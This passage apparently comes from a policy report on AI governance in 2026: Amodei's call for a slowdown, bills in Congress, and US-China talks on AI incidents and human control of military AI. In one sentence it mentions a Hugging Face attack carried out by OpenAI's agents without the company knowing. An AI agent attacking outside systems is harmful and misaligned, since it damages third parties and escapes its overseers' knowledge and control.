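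Amodei also asked Congress to let the government block models that are too dangerous and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in the same essay he backed tighter chip controls on China, and that hours later OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* contrasts his position with a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

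Congress may now be more receptive, since Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that Representative Lori Trahan was revising. It would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trump could still veto such a bill.

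### Talks between the United States and China

In 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither government gains from these dangers, so agreeing on them should be easier than agreeing on who leads.

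Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. A hotline between governments cannot help if neither knows what happened, and when the Hugging Face attack began, even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent announced on 10 November that the dialogue had begun and said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer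 China-US relations* (2026).

Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" and later only on major operations, so the scope is unclear. He mentioned no inspections, and in the same interview he insisted that American developers keep their lead. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreement there to let each side check some of the other's claims would be better evidence of restraint than another shared principle.
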